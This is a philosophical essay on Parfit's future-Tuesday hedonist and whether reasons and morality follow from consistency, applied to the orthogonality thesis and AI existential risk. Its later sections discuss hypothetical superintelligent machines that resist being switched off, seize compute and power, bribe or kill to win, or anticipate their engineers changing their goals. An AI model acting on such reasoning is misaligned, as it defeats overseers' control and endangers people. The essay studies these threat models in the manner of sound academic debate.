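*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a hedonist who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be, and cares equally about every part of it except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone would, but he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. It is easier to have firm intuitions about what he has reason to want than about what a paperclip maximiser does, because he is ordinary in every other way, while nobody has ever met anything like a paperclip maximiser.

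Parfit rules out every mistake that might explain this choice. The man knows that the operation will hurt much more on Tuesday. He agrees that he will be the one in pain, just as he would be on any other day. He knows that Tuesday is only a division of the calendar, and he has no other belief that might justify treating it differently. His indifference is, in Parfit's words, "a bare fact". Much of the later argument depends on how he feels once Tuesday comes. When the surgeon arrives, he will be as horrified as anyone else and will wish he had chosen Wednesday.

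### Why Parfit calls the preference irrational

Hume's followers would say that the man makes no mistake, since he has no false beliefs and chooses effective means to his ends. Parfit answers that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire can be irrational simply because it gives a person no reason to act on it.

He adds that a person's reason for doing something is seldom the desire to do it. If a woman helps a stranger, her reason is that he needs help. If she reads a novel, her reason may be that it is witty. In each case the reason is a fact about what she wants that makes it worth wanting. It is therefore irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and more irrational to want something worth avoiding. The hedonist can say only that the worse operation falls on a Tuesday, which does not count in its favour, and he writes that "preferring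 the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

Parfit calls fewer desires irrational than one might expect. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and he thinks neither attitude can be irrational. Nor, he thinks, can being unable to bear the sound of squeaking chalk. He even approves of a whim he takes from Nagel, the desire that there should be parsley on the moon. Choosing the worse of two pains is not always irrational either, because someone might do so as a penance or to become tougher. Parfit also uses the word "irrational" broadly, for anything open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He objects to discriminating between equally bad pains by drawing an arbitrary line.

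Two more of Parfit's imaginary characters draw such lines. One cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that, so he prefers three weeks of pain thirteen months from now to two weeks of pain eleven months from now. The other gives generously to victims of a fire or flood who live within a mile of his home, but nothing to those who live a mile and a quarter away. Both attitudes are crude versions of common ones, since many people care more about the near future and about their own community. Parfit is less sure that the common attitudes are irrational, though he said in an interview (Parfit, 1995) that the fact that an ordeal would be further off is no reason to postpone it if the delay will make it worse.

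The fact that a pain hurts just as much whatever day it comes on may not be enough to show that the hedonist is irrational. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, calls a similar argument excellent but "a two-edged sword". Someone else's pain also hurts just as much as one's own, so the argument would equally condemn anyone who cares more about himself than about others. Most people also care when a pain occurs. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a ten-hour operation without anaesthetic yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. He would much rather learn that he had suffered for ten hours yesterday, and he expects most people to agree. If this preference is not irrational, timing can sometimes matter, and critics of the hedonist have to show that his particular distinction between days is arbitrary. Much of Parfit's dispute with his opponents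 is about what makes a difference arbitrary.

### Williams's internal reasons

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, divides theories of reasons into two groups. On value-based theories (also called objectivism), such as his own, reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. On desire-based theories (also called subjectivism), they all come from what a person wants, or would want after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. Unlike Lois, who did not know about the salmonella in her fish, the hedonist knows all the facts that count against choosing pain on a future Tuesday and does not care about them.

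Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of the desire-based view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead from the motives she already has to a motive for doing it. He called these reasons internal. Deliberation in his sense includes correcting false beliefs, so he concluded that someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. It also includes imagining vividly what an outcome would be like and working out which of two conflicting aims matters more to her. Deliberation can therefore produce new desires and remove old ones.

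Williams doubted that there are any external reasons, which would apply to people whatever their motives. He asked how such a reason could persuade someone. If she can reason her way to it from what she already wants, it is an internal reason, and otherwise it is unclear what line of thought would lead her to it. He accepted the uncomfortable consequence that a man has no reason to take the medicine he needs if he has no interest in his health and no motive from which deliberation could produce that interest. Williams thought that other people can still call the man imprudent, and that they go wrong only when they insist that he also has a reason he is failing to see.

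Similarly, the hedonist has no desire on Monday to avoid pain on Tuesday, and we can suppose that imagining the operation in detail would not give him one. On Williams's account, he then has no reason on Monday to avoid the pain. We may pity him or think him very odd, but we cannot accuse him of failing to respond to a reason.

### The agony argument

Parfit thought this consequence absurd enough to refute every desire-based theory. *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel 2011) sets out his argument from *On What Matters*, which Sobel calls the Agony Argument. The argument is that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, that subjectivist theories cannot account for this reason, and that they are therefore false. An older objection to subjectivism was that it gives an amoral person no reason to be moral, but many subjectivists were content to accept that. It is much harder to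 accept that someone has no reason to avoid agony.

Parfit's example is someone who knows that agony is coming and has no desire now to avoid it, even after ideal deliberation. A subjectivist might object that nobody could be in agony without wanting it to stop, and Parfit more or less agrees. But the subjectivist theories he attacks count only the desires a person has now, or would have now after deliberating, so they exclude a desire that the person will have only once the agony begins.

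Sobel accepts that everyone has this reason but thinks subjectivists can explain it. When the agony comes, the sufferer will intensely dislike a sensation he knows as well as anyone can know anything. Subjectivists already trust attitudes that rest on accurate information about their object, so they can say he will then have a reason to escape it. To explain why he also has a reason now, Sobel proposes a "Reasons Transfer Principle": if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. The hedonist will have a reason on Tuesday to be out of pain, so he has a reason on Monday to book Wednesday.

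Parfit would deny that a subjectivist is entitled to this principle. He had already rejected a similar proposal from Michael Smith, who argued that someone indifferent to future Tuesdays draws an arbitrary distinction and so has less coherent, less unified desires than other people. Parfit replied that a distinction is arbitrary only if there is no reason to draw it. To call the hedonist's preference arbitrary, Smith must say that falling on a Tuesday gives no reason to care less about a pain and that being less painful does, which are claims about what is worth wanting. (Smith was not persuaded. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, argues that Parfit's criticisms of subjectivism are mistaken.)

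Sobel answers that the transfer principle involves no such claim. It does not specify what anyone should care about in the first place, and applies only if a person will care about something. It resembles the rule against circular preferences, which restricts the results of deliberation without favouring any goal, and which everyone allows subjectivists to use. If Parfit still insists that the principle belongs to objectivism, Sobel advises subjectivists to keep their view and stop calling it subjectivism.

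That seems right about the label, but the principle is too broad. If a kind man knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people, the principle appears to give him a reason today to help his later self do it. Sobel finds such cases difficult, sets them aside, and admits that his wording is a placeholder for something more detailed. He could restrict the principle to agony, but he would then have to explain why agony is special without saying that it is bad regardless of what anyone wants. It would be more promising to exclude future desires that conflict with a person's present values. The hedonist is merely indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so his present values do not conflict with his later desire to avoid it.

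*Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), a post on Chappell's blog, finds Parfit's argument persuasive but more ambitious than it needs to be, because it would also refute nihilists, who think nobody has a reason to do anything. A nihilist would deny that there is a reason to avoid agony, and Parfit can say little in reply except that there obviously is one.

If Parfit is right, the hedonist fails the substantive standard, and at least one preference is mistaken in itself. If Sobel is right, the hedonist breaks a rule about how a person's concerns should fit together over time, which is closer to a structural failure. That rule has no bearing on whether other goals, such as making paperclips, are worth pursuing. An agent that wanted to make paperclips today and would want to just as much tomorrow could follow it.

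### Bostrom's use of the case and Danaher's objection

Bostrom needs to claim only that the hedonist can have impeccable instrumental rationality, even if he lacks some sensitivity to "objective reason" that a fully rational agent would have. In planning his operation, for example, the hedonist can find the best surgeon and predict exactly how much it will hurt.

Danaher's complaint about a definitional game rests on his suggestion, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, that Parfit's example is convincing, if it is, because nobody very skilled at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning could stay indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The thicker kind of rationality would then develop from the thinner kind, and Bostrom could not set it aside by choosing a different word. *The Domain of Orthogonality* similarly denies that an agent with this indifference would in general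 have impeccable instrumental rationality.

Danaher offers three guesses about where the inconsistency might lie. The man's indifference might clash with his beliefs about his future existence, but Parfit stipulates that those beliefs are correct. It might violate an axiom of choice that requires some bias towards one's future self. But such an axiom is a standard for what to want, not a part of prediction or planning, so adding it would only make the concept thicker. The third guess, that the indifference conflicts with the man's other desires, is more serious.

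Parfit anticipated this kind of dispute in *Reasons and Persons*, where he considers a theorist who says that irrational desires would not survive clear thinking. If the theorist refuses to count anyone with such desires as thinking clearly, the claim is true by definition and achieves nothing. If the claim is factual, Parfit says, its truth is hard to predict. Danaher makes the factual claim and admits that little supports it. He has no idea whether anyone could create a superintelligent agent with this indifference, and he suspects that nobody will know until someone does.

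His objection therefore casts doubt on Bostrom's claim without refuting it. Bostrom concedes that very simple minds might not be able to have complicated goals, and he fairly asks why, if low intelligence rules out some goals, high intelligence shouldn't rule out any. Bostrom seems not to have addressed this, since in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) Danaher found little difference between the arguments in Bostrom's book and those in the earlier article. But even if Bostrom had to give up the Tuesday case, he would only be adding one very peculiar pattern of concern to the exceptions he already allows.

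### Paying twice to stay in the same place

A conflict with the man's other desires should show up in what he does. Suppose he is booked for an operation on Wednesday that will cause him 2 units of pain. The same operation on Tuesday would cause 10, because the good anaesthetist has the day off. To him, each unit of pain that he cares about is exactly as bad as losing £1, and the hospital charges £1 for each change of date.

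| | How bad Tuesday's operation seems to him | How bad Wednesday's operation seems to him | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2 | Pays £1 to move it to Tuesday |
| Tuesday morning | 10 | 2 | Pays £1 to move it back to Wednesday |

He has the operation on Wednesday, as he would have done anyway, but he is £2 poorer. Economists call this a money pump. Each payment makes sense when he makes it. On Monday he spends £1 to avoid something that seems as bad as losing £2, and on Tuesday he spends £1 to replace a pain of 10 with a pain of 2. Between the two payments, neither operation changes and he learns nothing new about either. He loses the money because the weight he gives to Tuesday's pain jumps from 0 to 10 at midnight.

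The loss also depends on poor foresight. A highly intelligent man would realise on Monday that he was going to reverse the change. He would then count leaving the appointment alone as a loss of 2, and moving it and then moving it back as a loss of 4, so he would leave it alone and the hospital would earn nothing.

The hospital might also offer to make Monday's change irreversible for an extra 50p. He would accept, because a total cost of £1.50 seems better to him than 2 units of pain on Wednesday. The next morning he would gladly pay up to £8 to escape, but he cannot. By planning ahead, he has avoided the money pump but ended up in agony. This counts against Danaher's view, because better prediction and planning have helped the man act on his indifference without weakening it.

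If the man remained indifferent to Tuesday's pain even when Tuesday came, his preferences would be stable and he would have no loss to avoid. He would weigh the two operations at 0 and 2 on both days, pay £1 on Monday and have the operation on Tuesday without complaint. Nobody could charge him for changing his mind, since he would not change it. A critic could still say that his preference was bad, but not that he was working against himself. However, he would no longer quite be Parfit's hedonist, who cares about the present in the normal way every day, including Tuesdays.

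Preferences that reverse as an event approaches are fairly common. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit describes deciding that in five minutes he will wrench a plaster off his leg, then easing it off hair by hair when the moment comes. He explains this by supposing that people discount the future, and do so most steeply over the next few moments. Someone who in March prefers a larger reward in June to a smaller one in May may have reversed that preference by the end of April. We would not call such a person unintelligent for this, and an intelligent person with this tendency plans around it, for example by putting the alarm clock on the far side of the room.

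### Hortense, Indy and a third man

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the hedonist looks less obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. She distinguished a version in which his preferences change at midnight from one in which they do not.

Street's character Hortense has preferences that change. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, retells the story. Hortense arranges painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified then and cancel, so she has to stop herself in advance. She might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital kicking and screaming. But on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan, so it has to work even when she uses that knowledge to resist. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself", and points out that she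 could avoid this by paying for the anaesthetic.

Street also doubts that Hortense meets Parfit's condition that the man has no false beliefs about personal identity. Hortense plots against her Tuesday self without mercy, so she does not seem to regard that self as "just as much her". This is not decisive, because a smoker may know that he is the one who will get the cough and still not care. Hortense's plotting shows a lack of concern, and Parfit's example was always about someone who had the right belief without the usual concern.

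Petersen argues that Hortense fails even by Bostrom's standard. Bostrom holds that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their present final goals, because they are more likely to achieve those goals if they still have them later. Hortense seems to change hers at the start and end of each Tuesday, so Petersen concludes that she violates goal preservation and is instrumentally irrational. If so, Bostrom chose a poor example, because the passage he quotes from Parfit includes the sentence about caring in the normal way on Tuesdays.

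The conclusion seems hasty, because having a reason to prevent a change in one's goals is different from being able to prevent it. A man who expects to be drunk by midnight and gives his car keys to a friend is planning well, even though he will want them back later. Hortense does the same when she hires the thugs. She would fall short only if she could easily stop the change and did not bother. If a pill could keep her indifferent all through Tuesday, she would take it on Monday. She would hardly ever resist taking it, because even on a Tuesday she does not care about later Tuesdays. Goal preservation would then make her indifference permanent instead of removing it.

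Petersen has a better point when he says that such a deep conflict is evidence of more than one agent. Hortense may plan flawlessly on both Monday and Tuesday, but she spends money and effort each day defeating the other day's plans. Whether she is highly intelligent over the whole week depends on whether we count one planner or two, and we cannot tell which from the example. Her irrationality is also the wrong kind for Bostrom's purpose, because anyone can see that her plans conflict without knowing whether pain is worth avoiding.

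Street's other character, whom Chappell calls Indy in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), has no such conflict. Because of some bizarre evolutionary history, Indy's psychology changes every seven days. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but he regards it with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He knows this in advance, so on other days he does not worry about Tuesday's pain either. He never regrets his choices, and nobody can exploit his preferences to take his money.

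Chappell objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon and lost track of the date, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His preferences may be responding to that difference in experience rather than to the day. Petersen agrees that Indy is coherent, and describes him as someone who always avoids the distress that pain normally causes but happens not to feel it on Tuesdays. Parfit's own account of pain supports this reading. According to Sobel, Parfit held that a sensation is agony only if the person having it dislikes it, so Indy has no agony to avoid on Tuesdays. On this account, Indy can be as intelligent as we like without being irrational.

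Chappell therefore proposes a third man, whose psychology is the same every day and whose preference refers to Tuesday as such. If he mistakenly thinks it is Wednesday, pain on a Tuesday feels as dreadful to him as it would on any other day. To test whether someone is like this, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. In the Tuesday session, the machine first makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain, and then causes intense suffering. The Wednesday session causes only moderate suffering.

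Someone truly indifferent to future Tuesdays chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday. Indy has to choose too, and Chappell thinks either answer is awkward for Street. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and his apparent indifference was only an ability not to suffer. If he chooses Tuesday, he will suffer terribly for no reason, and he no longer looks sensible. The dilemma shows that Indy seemed reasonable because of his calm, not because of his attitude to Tuesdays. It does not show that the third man is irrational. Chappell relies on intuition for that claim, and Williams would say that the intuition is a response only to imprudence.

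The third man is nonetheless the best candidate for someone who is fully intelligent but defectively rational. He will suffer, unlike Indy, and he does not change his mind at midnight, as Hortense does. While he is in the machine he will want the pain to stop, but only because he is wrong about the date, and he knew on Monday that he would be. His predictions are accurate, his plans work, and his preferences are consistent from one day to the next. If Parfit is right about reasons, the man's one failing is that he gives no weight to the fact that Tuesday's session will hurt more, whereas if Williams is right, even that is not a failing of reason. The verdict is less certain under Sobel's transfer principle, because the man's wish to escape will depend on a false belief. He is no less intelligent in Bostrom's sense on any of these views.

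Danaher could still doubt that such a capable mind would keep such a pointless preference. Perhaps it would drop the preference if it thought hard about its reasons for having it. But being good at prediction and planning would not by itself make it do so. A hospital could program a scheduler to minimise its patients' total pain on every day except Tuesday. The program would always give Tuesday's pain zero weight, so its preferences would be coherent and would never reverse. A better version would forecast each patient's pain more accurately, and so would more reliably schedule the most painful operations for Tuesdays.

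## Whether consistency alone rules out cruel ends

Parfit's hedonist harms only himself, but in *Morality as consistency in living* the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1999) answered Korsgaard with a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise the suffering in the world. We can suppose that this Caligula has none of the real emperor's reputed madness. He feeds his engineers well so that they build better dungeons, and he spares a prisoner today if that will let him hurt ten people next year. His preferences are not circular, and unlike Hortense he never wants to undo the plans he made the day before. An economist could describe him with a utility function that assigns higher values to worse suffering.

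Most people feel that Caligula has gone wrong, but it is hard to say what mistake in reasoning he makes. Some philosophers think he fails to understand. They argue that to grasp fully what a prisoner is going through, he would have to represent the pain as it feels, and that nobody can do that without being against it. Even if they are right, he does not need such a full grasp to plan. A doctor who has never had gallstones can predict very well how much they will hurt and what her patients will do to get rid of them.

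Gibbard's own view lets him condemn Caligula without finding any such mistake. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard, 2007), he treats the thought that one ought to do something as roughly a plan to do it. To think an act morally wrong is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in everyone else. He agrees with the philosopher G. E. Moore that two people could accept all the same scientific facts and still disagree morally. The one who is wrong, such as Caligula, need not have misunderstood a concept or made a logical error.

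Kantians think that consistency demands more than Gibbard's description suggests. The best-known Kantian test is whether someone could will that everybody act on the same principle. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adapts the test for machines and applies it to a man who steals a watch from an open display because he would like one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would add security and he could not get away with it. He therefore cannot consistently suppose that everyone acts on his reasons.

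The test rules out conduct that depends on others not behaving the same way. Caligula does better on it than the thief because his cruelty doesn't depend on this. He tortures a senator to add to the suffering in the world, and torture would usually still add to it if everyone with the same reason did the same. If universal torture killed people so quickly that total suffering fell, he would have to adopt a more careful principle, but only to keep victims alive for more suffering.

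### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) offers a longer argument from reflection to morality. She begins with a difference between people and other animals. A cat that wants a bird goes after it, but a person can notice a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. The strength of the desire cannot answer that question, because the desire is what she is questioning. For Korsgaard, a desire becomes a reason by surviving this scrutiny.

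Caligula can reflect in this way too. He notices that he wants to hurt the senator, wonders whether he should, and decides to do it on the principle that more suffering is better. Korsgaard accepts that nothing so far forces him to choose a different principle. Reflection requires people to act on some principle, but that principle could be to follow the desire of the moment or to look after their own interests. She uses "moral law" only for the requirement to act on principles that all rational beings could agree to follow together, and she says that it takes further argument to establish that requirement.

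Korsgaard next introduces practical identity, a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living. She thinks that our reasons express such identities and that our obligations come from what they forbid. A woman who values herself as a psychiatrist, for example, must not pass on her patients' secrets. Betraying the most important of these identities can seem worse than dying. Gibbard's Caligula is a problem here because he could have an identity that suits his goal. He might value himself as the scourge of humanity and feel ashamed of showing mercy. Korsgaard admits that her theory still contains "an element of relativism" at this stage.

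Korsgaard tries to limit the relativism by asking why people need practical identities at all. She answers that human beings are reflective animals, who cannot act without reasons and would have no reasons unless they valued themselves under some description. Once Caligula understands this, he can ask whether it matters that animals like him live up to their identities. If he says no, he loses all his reasons, including his reasons for being the scourge of humanity. So he must say yes, and in doing so he values his own humanity, meaning the reflective nature that his reasons come from. Korsgaard takes the idea from Kant, who saw that people treat things as important because those things are important to them, and concluded that they must regard themselves as important.

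Parfit would reject this step, because he thinks that reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting. If agony is bad because of what it is like, a person can have a reason to avoid it without first valuing herself. Someone who thinks that reasons do depend on people can also resist the step. A firefighter's work would be pointless without fires, but she does not have to value fires. Caligula could likewise admit that he would have no reasons if he were not a reflective animal, and still not value being one. Korsgaard would answer that humanity is the source of his reasons, not just a background condition for them. But a source need not have the value of what comes from it, since a worthless piece of grit can produce a valuable pearl.

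But if Caligula does value his own humanity, consistency requires him to grant that a prisoner's humanity has the same importance for the prisoner, and that the prisoner's wish to be untied is a reason for the prisoner. It does not make that wish a reason for Caligula. Korsgaard, the leading modern defender of the Kantian argument, notes that critics such as Williams always raise this objection to arguments of this kind, and she agrees with them. "Consistency is not what forces us to share our reasons," she writes.

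Korsgaard also claims that reasons are not private in the first place. She bases this on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about a language that only one person could ever understand. If someone names an indescribable sensation S, and the only test for S is whether she feels like saying "S", she can never be mistaken, and a word that cannot be misapplied has no meaning. Korsgaard takes this to show that meaning requires a lawgiver and someone who might disobey, and she thinks the same is true of reasons. One person can play both parts, but she must be able to bind others to a meaning or a reason in the same way she binds herself.

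Korsgaard's example is a man tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The man realises that he would not only dislike it but resent it, and would think the other person was obliged to stop. He would be claiming this simply as a person, and the stranger is a person too. He can carry on, but not as though nobody had given him a reason to stop. She thinks he could escape that reason only by hearing the stranger's words as noise, which is impossible for someone who knows the language.

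Korsgaard's comparison with language seems to establish less than she needs. By her own account, Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could in principle understand. Caligula can explain his reasons to anyone, and he understands his victims' reasons. A chess player likewise needs to understand why her opponent is attacking her queen, but understanding this gives her no reason to surrender it. Korsgaard's question about how he would like to be the victim does not trouble Caligula either. If he really wants as much suffering as possible, whoever suffers it, he has no grounds for resenting his own torture. Most bullies do resent being bullied, so the question may expose a real inconsistency in them.

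Even a Caligula who accepted the prisoner's reason would have to weigh it against his own. Korsgaard thinks the victim's appeal obliges a tormentor to stop, but she also allows that obligations can conflict and that moral ones need not always take priority. She defers the question of how to settle such conflicts.

### Gewirth's argument and Kornai's use of it

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from something even harder to deny, the fact that one acts for purposes. His Principle of Generic Consistency, published in 1978, tells every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, sets out the argument as a series of steps that an agent takes about itself. In outline they are:

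- I act voluntarily for some purpose.
- I therefore regard that purpose as good.
- I need freedom and well-being in order to act for any purpose at all.
- Freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
- I therefore have a right to them, which others must respect.
- Every other agent can say the same, so every agent has this right.

Caligula can accept every step before the claim that he has a right. A footballer needs to keep the ball to score and will do all she can to stop a defender taking it, but she does not think the defender has a duty to leave it with her. Caligula can regard his freedom in the same way, as something he needs and will fight for. If he never claims a right to it, he has made no claim that consistency would require him to extend to his prisoners.

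A computer check of the argument makes it easier to see what he is refusing. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) reconstructed Gewirth's reasoning in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises, but they had to add some premises that Gewirth had left out. One is that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to come about.

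The "ought" in Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formal language applies to states of affairs and does not specify whose duty it is to bring them about. Once it ought to be the case that Caligula is free, another added premise implies that his freedom ought to be possible, and a duty on everyone else not to interfere soon follows. The footballer would object to the first step. From her point of view she has to keep the ball, but she would not say that this ought to happen in any sense that binds the defender. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they were not trying to defend Gewirth's theory, and their proof makes this disagreement much clearer without resolving it.

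Kornai had called for such a check because he hoped to use the argument to restrain artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can act and reason for themselves at least as well as humans can. He wanted a moral limit as firm as the mathematical one that prevents any machine, whatever its intelligence or goals, from squaring the circle with ruler and compass. He wrote that Gewirth's argument, if free of errors, would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for any machine able to understand it. He quoted Bond's complaint that Gewirth turned wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence", and replied that this was exactly what he hoped to prove. *Safety without alignment* (2023), a follow-up to his proposal, says that the principle binds any human or machine if Gewirth's argument is sound, but describes much of the project as still a research plan.

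The comparison with the circle is misleading because the proof about the circle limits what a machine can do, while Gewirth's proof, even with true premises, would limit only what a machine could consistently believe. A machine that contradicted itself could still run a torture chamber. Kornai sees this difficulty and admits that the pain of contradiction is fairly mild, and that people function in contradiction with themselves all the time.

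### Street's coherent eccentrics

If these arguments fail, Caligula is one of many possible characters who have bizarre or appalling values but make no mistake of fact or consistency. Street calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics" in the article that introduced Hortense. The philosopher John Rawls imagined another, a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass and who, unlike Talia, can keep a careful tally.

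Philosophers often use such characters to argue against theories like Williams's, on which a person's reasons depend on what she already cares about. These theories seem to imply that Caligula has good reason to torture people, which sounds absurd. Street accepts the implication. She thinks that what matters to an agent, and therefore what it has reason to do, depends on the values it starts with and what follows from them given the facts. On this view, Caligula should torture more people, and almost everyone else should stop him because they start with different values. She suggests that this conclusion sounds worse than it is because people picture a familiar sort of person with one nasty taste added, when a being whose values all fit together around suffering would be much stranger.

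Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons come from what agents value, but rejects her step from valuing oneself under some description to valuing humanity. Korsgaard says that anyone who asks whether it matters what human beings do has to answer yes. Street replies that a person can answer the question only by relying on something they already value, so if Caligula sets all his values aside, he has no basis for an answer. If he keeps them, he may answer that human beings matter because they can suffer so much.

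This seems the better account of what reflection can achieve by itself, but it does not prove that Street is right about reasons. Parfit could agree that Caligula is perfectly coherent and add that he fails to see the most obvious reason there is. Neither expects consistency to reform Caligula, but they disagree about whether he can be fully consistent and still be wrong about what he has reason to do.

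### What a very intelligent agent would have to be like

If Korsgaard's Kantian argument worked, no reflective agent could hold the goal of maximising suffering consistently with its other attitudes. The structural standard of rationality, which seemed to permit any single goal, would then rule that one out without help from the substantive standard. This would threaten the orthogonality thesis only if high intelligence required that kind of coherence. Petersen likewise says that the Kantian view would guarantee ethical superintelligence only if an agent must be coherent to be intelligent.

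Some coherence is probably necessary, since an agent with circular preferences will waste its resources, but Caligula is already that coherent. Korsgaard's argument also requires an agent that asks whether its desires are reasons, and a machine might plan brilliantly without asking this. By her description it would resemble an animal, whose "desires are its will", though it would know far more than an animal does. It could still study itself. It might notice that one of its programs was wasting steel, or that its engineers were about to change its goal, and take both facts into account in its plans.

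Korsgaard has a reply. Anyone who does science has asked what they ought to believe, so they already face questions about reasons. She therefore expects alien scientists to share our most general concepts of what is right and good, though she allows that they might fill them in differently. A machine that did science might have to be reflective in the same way. This is plausible for beliefs, because a scientist who never questioned her first impressions would be a poor one. It is less clear why the machine should also question its final goals, since it can find out that an instrument is faulty without wondering whether paperclips are worth making.

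In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers described why the dispute would matter if machines began to design ever more intelligent successors. On the view he associates with Hume, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is, so the values of the early machines matter enormously. On Kant's view, a fully rational system would also be fully moral. If rationality increases with intelligence, machines would become more moral as they became more intelligent, and would presumably be benign. They would also be harder to control, because they might judge the values their designers gave them irrational and reject them.

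Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He notes that intelligence and rationality might be separable, and that Kant may have had in mind a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Intelligence might also affect values without making them more moral. Caligula illustrates the first two possibilities, since he is highly intelligent and lacks, at most, the special kind of rationality.

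Machines that did reason their way to correct values might still be bad for humans. Oxford University Press (2015) published a blog post arguing that it is too human-centred to assume otherwise, because superintelligent machines might conclude that people do not matter and set them aside for a higher purpose. Korsgaard's and Gewirth's conclusions would offer humans more protection, because they cover every reflective or purposive agent and humans are both. But the machines would have to recognise humans as agents, and Kornai worries that they might not. He points out that people who believed the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory saw little reason to consider the fish's well-being.

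## Machines that could question their own final goals

Korsgaard's argument applies only to agents that ask whether their own goals are worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would ask this. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis cannot support the conclusion people most often use it to support, that superintelligent machines might wipe us out. Their argument also raises a more basic difficulty, because a machine that wondered whether its final goal was good would need a standard to judge it by, and it is hard to think of a standard that is not just the same goal again or a further goal.

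### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual case for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction, in three lines:

- People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it (the "singularity claim").
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
- Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

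They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who expect machines to escape control mean general intelligence, a greater degree of whatever enables humans to cope with virtually every subject. People who defend the orthogonality thesis mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal and is what Legg and Hutter's formula measures. An argument fails if its main term changes meaning. For example, feathers are light and nothing light is dark, but it does not follow that there are no dark feathers, because "light" refers first to weight and then to colour.

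In their view, saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence does not help, because the orthogonality thesis would then be true of one part of the machine's mind. The machine needs its whole mind to escape control.

The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, which could be general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing. Müller and Cannon identify four possible explanations for why a superintelligent machine would not do the same: it cannot reflect on its goals, it can but would not, it would but would never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

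This fact supports their argument less than they suppose. It refutes the claim that general intelligence always leaves goals untouched. But humans also sometimes reflect for a lifetime and still keep terrible goals, and the case for existential risk requires only that some superintelligent machine might do the same.

If both premises are instead about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. Chess programs already play far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has described a chess machine that becomes a threat when it realises that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and weaker opponents would help it win more games. Müller and Cannon reply that this machine is considering matters outside its task, which is characteristic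 of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Once a machine can think like the general, they see no reason why it would not also ask whether its goal matters.

They illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent Go player, AlphaGo+++. The usual story credits it with thoughts such as:

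- I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank.
- I cannot win if someone switches me off.
- Killing all humans would improve my chances.

But the Go-playing machine apparently never thinks that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon say the line between these thoughts and the ones the machine does have is arbitrary.

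Their own examples suggest that taking more of the world into account when choosing means differs from questioning the end. The general abandons a battle because she wants to win the war, but she has not asked whether the war is worth winning. In another example, an adult lets a small child win at chess because he cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. Both have a broad view of their situation, and both change an instrumental goal to serve a further one. An agent could be extremely good at this and never try to question its final goals.

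### Why a machine would usually keep its goal

Häggström (2021), one of the writers who had told the story of the machine that rewrites its goals to placate its programmers, replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He goes through the four options. He rejects the idea that the machine could not reflect on its goals, because a superintelligent machine can by definition do any thinking that people can. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

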